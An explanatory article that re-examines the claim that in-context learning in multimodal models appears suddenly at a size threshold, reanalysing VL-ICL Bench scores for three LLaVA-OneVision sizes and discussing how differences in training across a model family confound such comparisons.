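# Does in-context learning in multimodal models appear suddenly at a certain model size? How to test for emergence across a model family

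## In-context learning with images, and what it means for an ability to emerge

In-context learning is the ability of an AI model to take on a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. Researchers first studied it closely in language models, which read and write text, and found that larger models did it better. Multimodal models, which take images as well as text and usually answer in text, can do it too. Given a few labelled photographs of an unfamiliar object, some can name it in a new photograph. It is less clear how their ability depends on size. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, compared three models of the same design, saw the ability clearly only in the largest, and concluded that it has a size threshold.

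### How a multimodal model reads an image

Developers build most multimodal models from existing parts. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design, in which developers attach a vision encoder to a finished language model through a connecting layer and continue training on images and text. The LLaVA-OneVision models (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are typical. Their vision encoder, SigLIP, turns a picture into a grid of numerical features. It has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), according to *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026). The connector, a small two-layer network, translates those features into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model, called the backbone, does the remaining processing. Li and colleagues used Qwen-2 as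 the backbone, partly because it comes in several sizes.

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and represents each one as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An image must be converted into vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 pixels on a side, and converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector. Further layers mix information between the patches' vectors, so the vector for a patch of fur can also contain some information about the dog around it. The connector gives each vector the same length as a word's vector, and the backbone then processes these visual tokens much as it processes words.

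The number of tokens per image varies widely between models. Gemma 3, a Google model, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, then averages these 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). LLaVA-OneVision uses 729 tokens for an image of 384 by 384 pixels. Its successor, described in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), keeps the three-part design but merges features in groups of four before the connector translates them.

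These counts matter for in-context learning because each worked example usually includes its own image. In the tests in *CoVeR* (2026), twelve images used 8,748 visual tokens in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision and 3,600 in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA-OneVision limits its token use by adding high-resolution crops only when the prompt contains a single image. Even without them, eight examples and a question, with one image each, take up 6,561 tokens in that model before any text is added.

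Developers can also build such a model through native multimodal pre-training, in which they train one model from scratch on text and images together. Wu and colleagues' models have no separate vision encoder, only a single layer that converts image patches into vectors. These models also have limited space for images. They can hold about 4,000 tokens at once, so Wu and colleagues cut the allowance per image from 1,536 tokens to 512 whenever the prompt contained examples.

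### Learning a task from the prompt

The vocabulary goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3. The standard way to teach a model a task had been fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Each example, an input together with its answer, is called a demonstration or shot, so an eight-shot prompt has eight and a zero-shot prompt has none.

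Zong and colleagues write the multimodal version as a probability. Given a test input x\*, an optional instruction I and a set S of demonstrations, a model with weights θ estimates

p_θ(y\* | x\*, I, S),

the probability of each possible answer y\*. Without demonstrations S drops out, which leaves p_θ(y\* | x\*, I). The model computes the estimate in one forward pass, a single run of the prompt through the network. An answer several tokens long takes one pass per token, but θ stays the same throughout.

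One of their tasks shows what S can contribute. The model sees a picture of two digits with a question mark between them, and the question mark stands for plus, minus or times. A two-shot prompt of this kind might open with an instruction to work out what the question mark means and calculate the result, and continue like this:

| Part of the prompt | Image | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
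| Demonstration | 1 ? 3 | What is the result? | 4 |
| Demonstration | 6 ? 2 | What is the result? | 8 |
| Query | 2 ? 7 | What is the result? | (left to the model) |

Without the demonstrations, the answer to the query could be 9, −5 or 14, depending on whether the operation is addition, subtraction or multiplication. The first demonstration shows that it is addition, since only addition turns 1 and 3 into 4. To use that demonstration, the model must read the digits from the image, infer the operation and apply it to the query.

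The model already knew how to add, and the demonstrations only indicated that addition was wanted, so it may not have learned anything here. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task afresh or recognises one it met in training, and their term covers both. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by inventing words. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) attached a vision encoder to a language model of 7 billion parameters whose weights they kept fixed. They showed it pictures of two kinds of object under nonsense names such as "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to name a new picture. This tests fast binding, which is learning from the prompt that an invented word names a visual category. With five different pictures of each kind, the model gave the right name 58.9% of the time, compared with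 50% for random guessing. With five kinds of object, it did no better than chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, and two of those that Zong and colleagues tested passed 90% on the two-name version.

Plotting a model's accuracy against the number of shots gives its shot curve. The few-shot gain is the height of that curve at k shots above its starting point:

G_k = (accuracy with k shots) − (accuracy with none),

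for the same model and the same task. On the operator puzzles, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, went from 24% with no demonstrations to 92% at its best, a gain of 68 points. VILA-7B, a smaller open model, started at 28.3% and never did better than that with demonstrations. A gain can therefore be zero, and it can also be negative.

A positive gain can also mislead. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, some models answered "I don't know" where the answer key had "Unanswerable", and were marked wrong. They learned the expected wording from the demonstrations. When Zong and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers meant the same thing, the gains on standard question-answering and captioning tests nearly vanished. On the two-name task, Phi-3-Vision rose from 0% to 50%, which is the accuracy expected from choosing randomly between the two names. Few-shot gain should be read alongside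 the chance level, the accuracy of guessing at random among a stated set of answers.

### What it means for an ability to emerge

The usual definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. For tasks given through demonstrations, they count an ability as emergent if accuracy stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. Scale can mean the number of parameters or the amount of training computation.

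One of their examples is arithmetic on two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while models in Google's LaMDA family did so until they reached 68 billion. The scale at which an ability emerges therefore depends on the model family (models built by one recipe that differ mainly in size), and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

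They also call a prompting technique emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. For example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Giving demonstrations is also a technique, so in-context learning can emerge in either of two senses: few-shot accuracy can rise above chance, or few-shot gain can rise above zero. Either can happen without the other. Phi-3-Vision had a gain on the two-name task without beating chance, and a model that answers well with no demonstrations can beat chance without any gain. A convincing case of emergent in-context learning would show both.

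In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found that academic work most often uses Wei and colleagues' definition, but that people also call any ability emergent if it develops without being an explicit aim of training. In-context learning is emergent by default in this looser sense, however it changes as models grow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell set a stricter standard. They hold that no accuracy curve can establish emergence by itself, and ask for an identified mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour.

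### Three claims about size

The claim that in-context learning "emerges with scale" can mean that larger models gain more from demonstrations, that models below some size gain nothing, or that the gain appears abruptly at that size. Each meaning needs different evidence.

Growth, the least demanding criterion, requires the gain from demonstrations to increase with model size, on the same tasks and with the same number of shots. Brown and colleagues found this pattern for text. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and few-shot accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy did. However, they described the improvement on most tasks as relatively smooth, so their result supports growth but gives no reason to expect a threshold. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues made an early comparison with images, using questions that require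 outside knowledge. Four demonstrations raised accuracy from 4.0% to 6.6% with a backbone of 400 million parameters, and from 5.9% to 12.6% with one of 7 billion. Both models improved, and the larger one improved more. This measure can understate learning when accuracy is already high, because a model that scores 90% without demonstrations can gain at most ten points, however well it learns from them.

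A size threshold also requires no gain in the smaller models and a clear gain in the larger ones. A measured gain of zero means only that any gain was too small for the test to detect, so the claim depends on how precise the test was at the small sizes. One small model with a dependable gain would refute a threshold above its size, at least for that family and task. The 400-million-parameter model's 2.6-point gain would do so if it is more than noise, but Tsimpoukelli and colleagues gave no margin of error for it. Failure in the largest model of a family is also weak evidence that a still larger model would fail. Given one demonstration, GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on it at 540 billion.

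A change is abrupt if it happens over a narrow range of model sizes. Showing this requires several models close together in size, with little or no gain in one and most of the eventual gain in the next. Widely spaced models cannot show it. Berti and colleagues cite a well-known case from Ganguli and colleagues, in which accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step spans a thirteenfold increase in size, so accuracy could have climbed steadily between those two models. Researchers also dispute how much all-or-nothing scoring contributes to such apparent leaps.

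A threshold can occur without an abrupt change, and the reverse is also possible. The gain might be zero up to a billion parameters and then rise slowly over the next hundredfold increase in size. It might also jump from five points to forty without ever having been zero.

Whether abilities emerge abruptly matters most to forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says sudden jumps make planning difficult because it is hard to anticipate when AI systems will acquire strategically important abilities, but adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. Some prediction may still be possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a method from Snell and colleagues that uses only small models to predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

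## The three-size comparison of LLaVA-OneVision models

LLaVA-OneVision comes in three sizes, with language-model backbones of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (0.5B, 7B and 72B). Zong and colleagues gave all three models the same tasks and raised the number of demonstrations step by step. They picked this family because its models share an architecture and training data, so the main difference between them is backbone size.

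The paper's main text supports the claim of a size threshold with plots for three tasks. The appendix has scores for all six tasks tested, and on some of them the smaller models gain about as much from demonstrations as the largest one.

### The six tasks

The tasks come from VL-ICL Bench, which Zong and colleagues built for their study. The comparison leaves out four of its ten tasks because they require the model to produce an image, and LLaVA-OneVision answers in text. Each of the remaining six opens with an instruction. The more the instruction explains, the less the model has to learn from the demonstrations.

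Two tasks use MiniImageNet, a collection of photographs of lions, school buses and other things. Fast Open-Ended MiniImageNet is the two-name version of the fast-binding test that Tsimpoukelli and colleagues introduced. The number of shots on this task is the number of pictures per name, so a five-shot prompt contains ten labelled pictures. The prompt's instruction is to answer with a single word or phrase, but it doesn't list the two names, so a model can answer "lion" instead of one of those names.

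Each item in Fast Matching MiniImageNet consists of two photographs and the question, "Do the two images satisfy the induced relationship?" The relationship is always that both show the same kind of object, but the model has to work that out from the demonstrations. Zong and colleagues describe invented keywords for the relationship in their paper, but the answers in their released dataset are Yes and No, split evenly across the 400 test pairs.

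In Operator Induction, a question mark between two digits stands for plus, minus or times. Zong and colleagues split the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9 into 80 for demonstrations and 20 for testing. They used each test pair with all three operators, which makes 60 questions. The prompt includes a list of the three possible operations and an instruction to infer the right one from the examples. Interleaved Operator Induction uses the same puzzles but puts each digit in a separate image, so an eight-shot prompt holds 18 images instead of 9.

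In CLEVR Count Induction, each image shows a scene of simple objects that differ in size, shape, colour and material. The question is only an attribute and a value, such as the colour red, and the correct answer is the number of objects that match. The instruction tells the model to find the matching objects but not to count them, so the model has to infer that from the demonstrations.

In TextOCR, the model copies out the text inside a red box. The instruction fully describes this task. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed enough prompt makes demonstrations unnecessary on TextOCR, and they used their detailed instructions in the main experiments.

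### How the comparison worked

Zong and colleagues used zero, one, two, four and eight shots on most tasks. On the two MiniImageNet tasks they stopped at five, since the dataset has only five example pictures for each invented name. (One appendix table labels the last fast-binding column as eight shots. It must mean five, because the 72B model's scores there match its five-shot scores elsewhere in the paper.)

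The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt would always produce the same answer. Zong and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds and averaged the results. Without demonstrations, the three runs gave identical scores, so the spread in the other scores comes from which demonstrations each run drew.

The test sets are small, with 60 questions for each version of the operator task, 200 each for fast binding, counting and reading, and 400 for Fast Matching. One extra correct answer raises the score by 1.7 percentage points on the operator tasks but by only 0.25 points on Fast Matching.

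| Task | Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 (5 on MiniImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast binding | 0.5B | 0.0 | 20.3 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| | 7B | 0.0 | 13.5 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| | 72B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 88.0 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Fast Matching | 0.5B | 0.0 | 8.9 | 34.8 | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| | 7B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | 72B | 0.0 | 28.5 | 58.1 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Operator Induction | 0.5B | 21.7 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
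| | 7B | 35.0 | 45.0 | 41.1 | 45.6 | 28.3 |
| | 72B | 33.3 | 75.6 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | 0.5B | 13.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| | 7B | 38.3 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 20.6 |
| | 72B | 38.3 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 47.8 |
| CLEVR counting | 0.5B | 0.0 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| | 7B | 5.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 28.3 |
| | 72B | 0.5 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| TextOCR | 0.5B | 16.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 25.5 |
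| | 7B | 39.0 | 35.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 44.7 |
| | 72B | 48.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 51.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.*

### What Zong and colleagues concluded

Zong and colleagues write that the 72B model improves with more shots on every task. On Interleaved Operator Induction and Fast Matching, they say, the 0.5B and 7B models do worse than chance as shots increase. They infer that the 72B model "understands the tasks" while the smaller models fail, and they take this as a sign of an "emergent threshold". They repeated this conclusion on their ICLR 2025 poster.

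The 72B model finished above its starting accuracy on all six tasks, but the gain ranged from 98 points on fast binding to 3 points on reading. Its accuracy rose at every step only on Fast Matching, although on fast binding it slipped by just a third of a point at the end. On Operator Induction, it scored best with one demonstration and was 18 points lower with eight.

Because the curves wobble like this, the few-shot gain depends on which shot count one picks. Zong and colleagues also use a summary that takes in the whole curve, which they call ICL efficiency (ICL is short for in-context learning). It is the area between the shot curve and a flat line at zero-shot accuracy, as a share of the whole plot. For shot counts k₀ = 0, k₁, …, kₘ and few-shot gains G₀ = 0, G₁, …, Gₘ, it comes to

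E = (1/kₘ) × Σ (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) × (Gᵢ + Gᵢ₊₁)/2,

where the sum runs over the steps from one shot count to the next. On Operator Induction, the 72B model's gains at one, two, four and eight shots were 42.2, 27.2, 35.6 and 24.4 points. The four strips under that curve have areas of 21.1, 34.7, 62.8 and 120.0, and dividing their sum by 8 gives 29.8. The step from four to eight shots covers half the range, so the scores at those two points weigh most. A negative value means that demonstrations did more harm than good overall.

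Zong and colleagues published this figure for the 72B model on every task. The same calculation on their scores gives the values for the smaller models:

| Task | Gain at most shots: 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Efficiency: 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast binding | +41.3 | +49.5 | +98.3 | 30 | 37 | 68 |
| Fast Matching | +48.2 | +50.0 | +70.3 | 32 | 38 | 51 |
| Operator Induction | −15.0 | −6.7 | +24.4 | −14 | 5 | 30 |
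| Interleaved Operator Induction | −11.7 | −17.8 | +9.4 | −8 | −18 | 3 |
| CLEVR counting | +24.3 | +22.8 | +41.8 | 14 | 25 | 33 |
| TextOCR | +9.0 | +5.7 | +3.2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |

If every task had a size threshold between 7B and 72B, the values in the 0.5B and 7B columns would all be near zero or negative, and those in the 72B column would be clearly positive. Only the two operator tasks come close to this pattern.

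### Fast binding and Fast Matching

All three models start at zero on fast binding because no model can produce an invented name it has not seen. The 72B model reaches 88.0% with two pictures per name and 98.7% with four. The 7B model climbs just as quickly at first but stops at 49.5%, and the 0.5B model reaches 41.3%.

As with Phi-3-Vision, the 7B model's gain of almost 50 points is no more than random choice between the two names would produce. The model may have learned to answer with an invented name but not which name belonged to which object. Random choice would also produce most of the 0.5B model's gain. Few-shot gain shows no threshold because every model improves a great deal, but accuracy above chance shows a very clear one between 7B and 72B.

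With only one picture per name, the order of the models is reversed. The 0.5B model scores 20.3%, the 7B model 13.5% and the 72B model 12.7%. Zong and colleagues examined typical errors across the models they tested and found that on this task models often gave the object's real name, though less often with more examples. That might explain the reversal, because a better model has a stronger tendency to say "lion" when it sees a lion, and one example may not be enough to override it. Zong and colleagues did not break the errors down by model size, so this is a guess. A comparison at one shot alone would have suggested that fast binding gets worse with scale.

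Fast Matching follows a similar course. Both smaller models improve with more shots, whereas Zong and colleagues say that they perform worse than chance as shots increase, which suggests a decline. The 0.5B model goes from 0% to 49.9% at four shots and 48.2% at five, and the 7B model goes from 0% to 50.0%. Both score below 50% at one and two shots, but the 7B model scores exactly 50% from four shots on, with no variation between the three runs, which is the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every pair.

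The corrected description still leaves a gap between the sizes. The 72B model passes 50% at two shots and reaches 70.3% at five, which on 400 pairs is about 80 more right answers than the 7B model gets. That is still much weaker than the near-perfect score on fast binding, even though the task has only two possible answers. The gap doesn't show in the efficiency scores, which rise fairly evenly from 32 to 38 to 51, because most of the area under each curve comes from the climb between 0% and 50%.

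### The two operator tasks

The three models show the largest qualitative differences on Operator Induction. With one demonstration, the 0.5B model's accuracy falls from 21.7% to 6.7%, and it does not recover with more. The 7B model gains 10 points, from 35.0% to 45.0%, while the 72B model gains 42, from 33.3% to 75.6%. The 7B and 72B models start at about the same accuracy, roughly what a model would get by always adding, so their starting points don't explain the difference in their gains.

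This looks like steep growth across all three sizes rather than a threshold between 7B and 72B, at least at one shot. The 7B model also beats its zero-shot score at two and four shots, and falls below it only at eight, to 28.3%. A researcher who tested these models only at eight shots would find a loss at 7B and a gain at 72B, and could reasonably call that a threshold, even though both models gain at four shots. The 7B model's gain of 10 points is six puzzles out of 60, so it may be partly due to chance, but it appears at two separate shot counts.

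The 72B model's peak at one shot makes some sense, because a single demonstration usually shows which operator the question mark stands for. Only a few digit pairs are ambiguous, such as 2 ? 2 = 4, which fits both addition and multiplication, or 3 ? 0 = 3, which fits both addition and subtraction. Further demonstrations mostly repeat the same information and make the prompt longer. Still, the model's accuracy on this task rises with the first shot, drops to 60.6% at two, partly recovers at four, and falls to 57.8% at eight, so it does not improve steadily with more shots.

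In the interleaved version, the 7B and 72B models both score 38.3% zero-shot, or 23 of 60 puzzles. The 7B model drops to 15.0% with one demonstration and scores only 20.6% with eight. With any number of demonstrations tested, it stays at least 16 points below its zero-shot score. The 0.5B model falls from 13.3% to 1.7%. Zong and colleagues describe these declines.

The evidence that the 72B model learns from these demonstrations is much weaker. It scores 42.8% with one demonstration, 41.1% with two and 36.7% with four, the last slightly below its score with no demonstrations. With eight it reaches 47.8%, which is five or six more puzzles than with none, but that average has a spread of 10 points across the three runs, the widest of any LLaVA-OneVision score in the comparison. The clearest difference between the sizes on this task is that demonstrations badly disrupt the 7B model but not the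 72B model. This is an advantage for the larger model, but it doesn't show that the model learns the operator from the examples. The 7B model did benefit from one to four demonstrations on the single-image version of the same 60 puzzles, so its losses here depend on how the puzzle is presented.

### Counting and reading

On CLEVR counting, a single demonstration raises the 7B model's score from 5.5% to 38.2% and the 72B model's from 0.5% to 37.2%. The two models stay within two points of each other at two and four shots. These shot counts alone would give no reason to propose a threshold between 7B and 72B on this task, since the models score about the same despite a tenfold difference in size.

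The 7B and 72B models separate at eight shots, where the 7B model drops to 28.3% and the 72B model rises to 42.3%. The 0.5B model gains little from the first demonstration but keeps improving, and at eight shots it reaches 24.3%, only four points below the 7B model. So the smallest model does learn something from demonstrations here, though it needs more of them. Part of its gain probably comes from learning that the answer should be a number. Zong and colleagues found that models given few or no examples often rephrased the question or remarked that the object was present, while models given more examples answered with counts, though often wrong ones.

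The choice of demonstrations can matter more than the step from 7B to 72B. In a separate experiment, Zong and colleagues chose demonstrations whose images most resembled the test image, instead of drawing them at random. The 7B model's best counting score rose from 38.2% to 48.0%, higher than the 72B model's score at any shot count with random demonstrations. The 7B model's score with random demonstrations therefore understates what it can learn from a prompt. They did not try this with the 72B model, which might have improved as well.

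The TextOCR results don't support a threshold. Larger models read better, with zero-shot scores of 16.5%, 39.0% and 48.5%, but the few-shot gain at eight shots shrinks with size, from 9.0 points to 5.7 to 3.2. The 72B model's curve is almost flat, and its gain equals about six images out of 200. This is expected when the instruction already explains the task. Demonstrations can still help a little by showing the expected format, since a common mistake was to copy extra words from outside the box.

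The 0.5B model's score on this task falls from 16.5% to 2.3% with one demonstration, then climbs to 25.5% with eight. Its final gain is the largest of the three models, but its efficiency is negative because of the earlier drop. Neither number reliably shows whether the model learned the task from the prompt, because it already had the instruction and the first few demonstrations seem to have interfered with its performance.

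### Which tasks fit a threshold

A second group's scores allow a partial check of the step from 7B to 72B. *Meta-Adaptive Prompt Distillation for Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (2025), which presents a new way to train models for few-shot tasks, reports both models' results on the four VL-ICL tasks with one image in each example. It gives one in-context score per task, and each is close to the average of Zong and colleagues' scores over all the prompts with demonstrations. The 72B model leads by 75.1% to 42.1% on fast binding and by 69.1% to 41.7% on Operator Induction. Its lead on TextOCR is 52.2% to 42.3%, about the same as the difference between the two models with no demonstrations, and its lead on counting is only 37.2% to 34.9%. The two sets of results agree on which of these tasks size matters for. The paper has no results for the 0.5B model or for the two tasks with paired images.

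Of the tasks, Fast Binding best fits a threshold between 7B and 72B, if the test is accuracy above chance. The 72B model leads by about 40 points at two shots and by nearly 50 at four and five, far more than the scores vary between runs. Fast Matching also fits, with a smaller margin. On both tasks, the smaller models have large few-shot gains but don't get past 50%, so the claim that they fail to improve with demonstrations is wrong as stated.

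Interleaved Operator Induction shows the pattern expected of a threshold, with negative gains at 0.5B and 7B and a positive gain at 72B, but the positive gain is small and unsteady. Operator Induction has a large gain at 72B and a smaller one at 7B that disappears at eight shots. Operator Induction fits a threshold only if one treats the 7B gain as noise or looks only at the longest prompt. Otherwise, its gain grows with model size.

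CLEVR counting and TextOCR do not show a size threshold. The 7B model learns to count from one demonstration as well as the 72B model does, and even the 0.5B model gains 24 points by eight shots. On TextOCR, no size gains much because the demonstrations contain little that the models can learn from. Zong and colleagues based their case for emergence mainly on Interleaved Operator Induction and Fast Matching, but their scores on fast binding support it more strongly. Even there, the threshold can apply only to this family, since InternLM-XComposer2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different design, reached 91% on the same test.

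## What stays fixed and what changes across a model family

A gap between the 7B and 72B models can be attributed to size only if little else differs between them. Zong and colleagues assume that the three models share an architecture and training data. That holds for the image training, apart from one setting, but it is less true of the backbones, because the smallest one was trained on a larger and more loosely filtered collection of text than the other two.

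### How the three models learned from images and text

Li and colleagues trained every model in the same stages. They started by training only the connector, on 558,000 examples. They then trained the whole model, including the vision encoder, in three stages. The first of these used 4 million examples chosen to add knowledge, almost all of them synthetic. The second used 3.2 million single-image tasks, and the third used 1.6 million examples that mixed single images, groups of images and video. Before that last stage, the training data included no prompts with several separate images, which few-shot prompts contain.

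Li and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, at every model size. After the first stage, the batch size, which is the number of examples in each update, was 512 for the smallest model and 256 for the other two. The 0.5B model therefore had about 17,000 updates on the remaining 8.8 million examples, and the larger models had about 34,000.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba trained the backbones. The company first filtered its text down to 7 trillion tokens, then relaxed the quality threshold and obtained 12 trillion. A model trained on the larger set was not significantly better, so the company used the smaller, cleaner set for its larger models and trained only the 0.5B model on all 12 trillion tokens.

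| | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | SigLIP, about 0.4B | same | same |
| Connector parameters | 1.8 million | 20 million | 72 million |
| Whole model | 0.8B | 8.0B | 73.2B |
| Examples in image training | 9.4 million | same | same |
| Learning rate, backbone and connector* | 0.00001 | same | same |
| Learning rate, vision encoder* | 0.000002 | same | same |
| Batch size* | 512 | 256 | 256 |
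| Tokens per image in multi-image prompts | 729 | same | same |
| Backbone layers | 24 | 28 | 80 |
| Backbone width (numbers per token vector) | 896 | 3,584 | 8,192 |
| Context length in text training | 32,768 tokens | same | same |
| Text tokens in pre-training | 12 trillion | 7 trillion | 7 trillion |

*\*After the first stage.*

Most of the unwanted differences are between the 0.5B and 7B models. The 7B and 72B models had the same amount of training text, the same images, the same batch size and the same initial encoder. The strongest evidence for a threshold is the fast-binding gap of nearly 50 points between these two better-matched models. The 0.5B model's failures are harder to interpret, although its extra text is unlikely to have caused them.

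The context length is unlikely to have caused them either. The 18 images in an eight-shot prompt for Interleaved Operator Induction take up 13,122 tokens, well within the 32,768 that the Qwen2 models could handle by the end of their text training. The images do take up far more than the maximum of about 7,290 visual tokens that Li and colleagues set for image training, but this was true for all three models.

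### How a fixed encoder affects the comparison

The backbone grows 144-fold across the family while the encoder stays the same size. The encoder makes up half of the smallest model and about half a per cent of the largest. Tests on this family therefore measure the effect of enlarging the backbone alone, and enlarging the whole model might have a different effect.

A fixed encoder can hide the effect of backbone size. If its features don't distinguish two small objects, a larger backbone cannot count them separately, and the shot curves of the two larger models will look alike. The 7B and 72B models' similar scores on CLEVR counting would fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

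Li and colleagues suggest that perception in their models may depend mainly on the vision module. As evidence, they say the 7B model beat the 0.5B model by only 0.5 points on PerceptionTest, a video benchmark. But their results table lists 57.1% for the 7B model and 49.2% for the 0.5B model, a difference of 7.9 points. BLINK, a set of visual puzzles that often involve several images, better supports their suggestion. The three models scored 52.1%, 48.2% and 55.4% on it, from smallest to largest.

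The encoder can also contribute to a size effect, because Li and colleagues continued to train it together with each backbone, at a fifth of the backbone's learning rate. The three resulting encoders are the same size but have different weights, and the one trained with the 72B backbone may be better. Some of the 72B model's advantage could then come from encoding images more accurately.

The smallest model may have a further bottleneck. The SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3 produces vectors of 1,152 numbers, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), and LLaVA-OneVision's encoder appears to do the same. A two-layer connector from 1,152 numbers to the 0.5B backbone's 896 would need 1,152 × 896 + 896 × 896 weights, or 1.8 million, which matches the size Li and colleagues report. The connector must therefore compress each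 image vector. The other two backbones are wider than the encoder's output, so their connectors don't need to.

### One recipe for unequal models

The same training recipe may suit some models in a family better than others. For example, a learning rate that works well for a 7B model might be too high or too low for a 72B one. Li and colleagues write that they trained with the computing power available, without extensively testing individual components beforehand.

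Li and colleagues gave the largest batches to the weakest backbone, but later experiments suggest that stronger backbones may do better with larger batches. For *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, researchers at Meituan and Tsinghua University trained five models with backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each at five batch sizes. The best batch size rose with the backbone's ability on text and with the amount of image data. Li and colleagues' batch sizes could therefore have put the 0.5B model at a disadvantage and exaggerated the effect of size, but nobody has measured by how much.

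An equal amount of image data may also favour the stronger backbones. The same researchers fitted a formula to their models' average accuracy P on multimodal benchmarks:

P = A·S + (B₀ − B_m·S)·ln D + P₀.

S is a score for the backbone's ability on text, D is the amount of image training data, and the other letters are constants. The term in brackets is the benefit from more data, which shrinks as S rises. With their constants for backbones without instruction tuning, doubling the data adds about 1.3 points for the weakest backbone they used and about 0.8 for one with 72 billion parameters. More image training would help a small model catch up, but only by about half a point per doubling, which is much smaller than the gap on fast binding. However, the formula describes zero-shot accuracy, and few-shot gain might respond differently.

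Shared data can hide a size effect as well. Li and colleagues' training set includes 25,100 examples from TextOCR and several thousand questions about CLEVR and similar scenes. All three models were trained on the same data, so none had an unfair advantage. But there is less for demonstrations to add when a model has already been trained on the task, which may be another reason the few-shot gains on TextOCR were so small.

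### The gap between 7B and 72B

No LLaVA-OneVision model lies between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so this family can't show whether a threshold is at 10 billion or 60 billion. The gap also makes it hard to tell which aspect of size matters. From 0.5B to 7B, the backbone's width grows fourfold, while its layer count rises only from 24 to 28. From 7B to 72B, its width grows 2.3-fold and its layer count rises from 28 to 80.

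Each layer is one more processing step between reading the prompt and answering. If fast binding needs many steps in sequence, it will appear to require 72 billion parameters when it requires depth. A narrower model with 80 layers might then succeed with far fewer parameters.

Qwen2's 1.5B model offers a partial test at the lower end of the family. It has 28 layers, like the 7B model, but is less than half as wide, so adding it would show what width contributes at a constant depth. Anyone with enough computing power could do this, since LLaVA (2024), the project behind the models, has released the training code and data. Qwen2 has no equivalent model between 7B and 72B. Its only model in that range is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

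### Three ways to compare sizes

Testing models that developers have already released takes the fewest resources of any way to study size. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on more than 29,000 questions each, without training anything. They studied inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They warn that models with the same family name can differ in their encoder, training data, later tuning and image processing, as well as in their backbone. Researchers who rely on released models can choose which of these differences to accept, but they can't remove them.

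A second option is to apply one recipe to many backbones. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* does this with 34 backbones, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using LLaVA-OneVision's architecture and the same image data, batch size and learning rates for all of them. This controls everything after the text training, but the backbones still differ in what they learned during it. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B have almost the same number of parameters, yet their errors during image training followed clearly different curves. Size comparisons are therefore safer within one series of backbones, such as Qwen3, than across several.

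This design takes a lot of compute. The project used 25,000 GPU-days on Nvidia H800 chips, an average of about 735 per backbone. Apart from one mixture-of-experts model, it has no backbone between 10 and 72 billion parameters, which leaves a gap in the same place as LLaVA-OneVision's. The researchers tested their models only without demonstrations, but they have released model weights, so others could run few-shot tests on them with little compute.

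Training every model from scratch gives the most control. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on a shared collection of 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, with no pretrained encoder or backbone whose history could differ between sizes. However, each model needs its own full training run, and such runs are usually short. Wu and colleagues' text collection is less than a twentieth the size of the one used to train Qwen2-7B. If a small model from such a family fails to learn from demonstrations, it may have had too little training.

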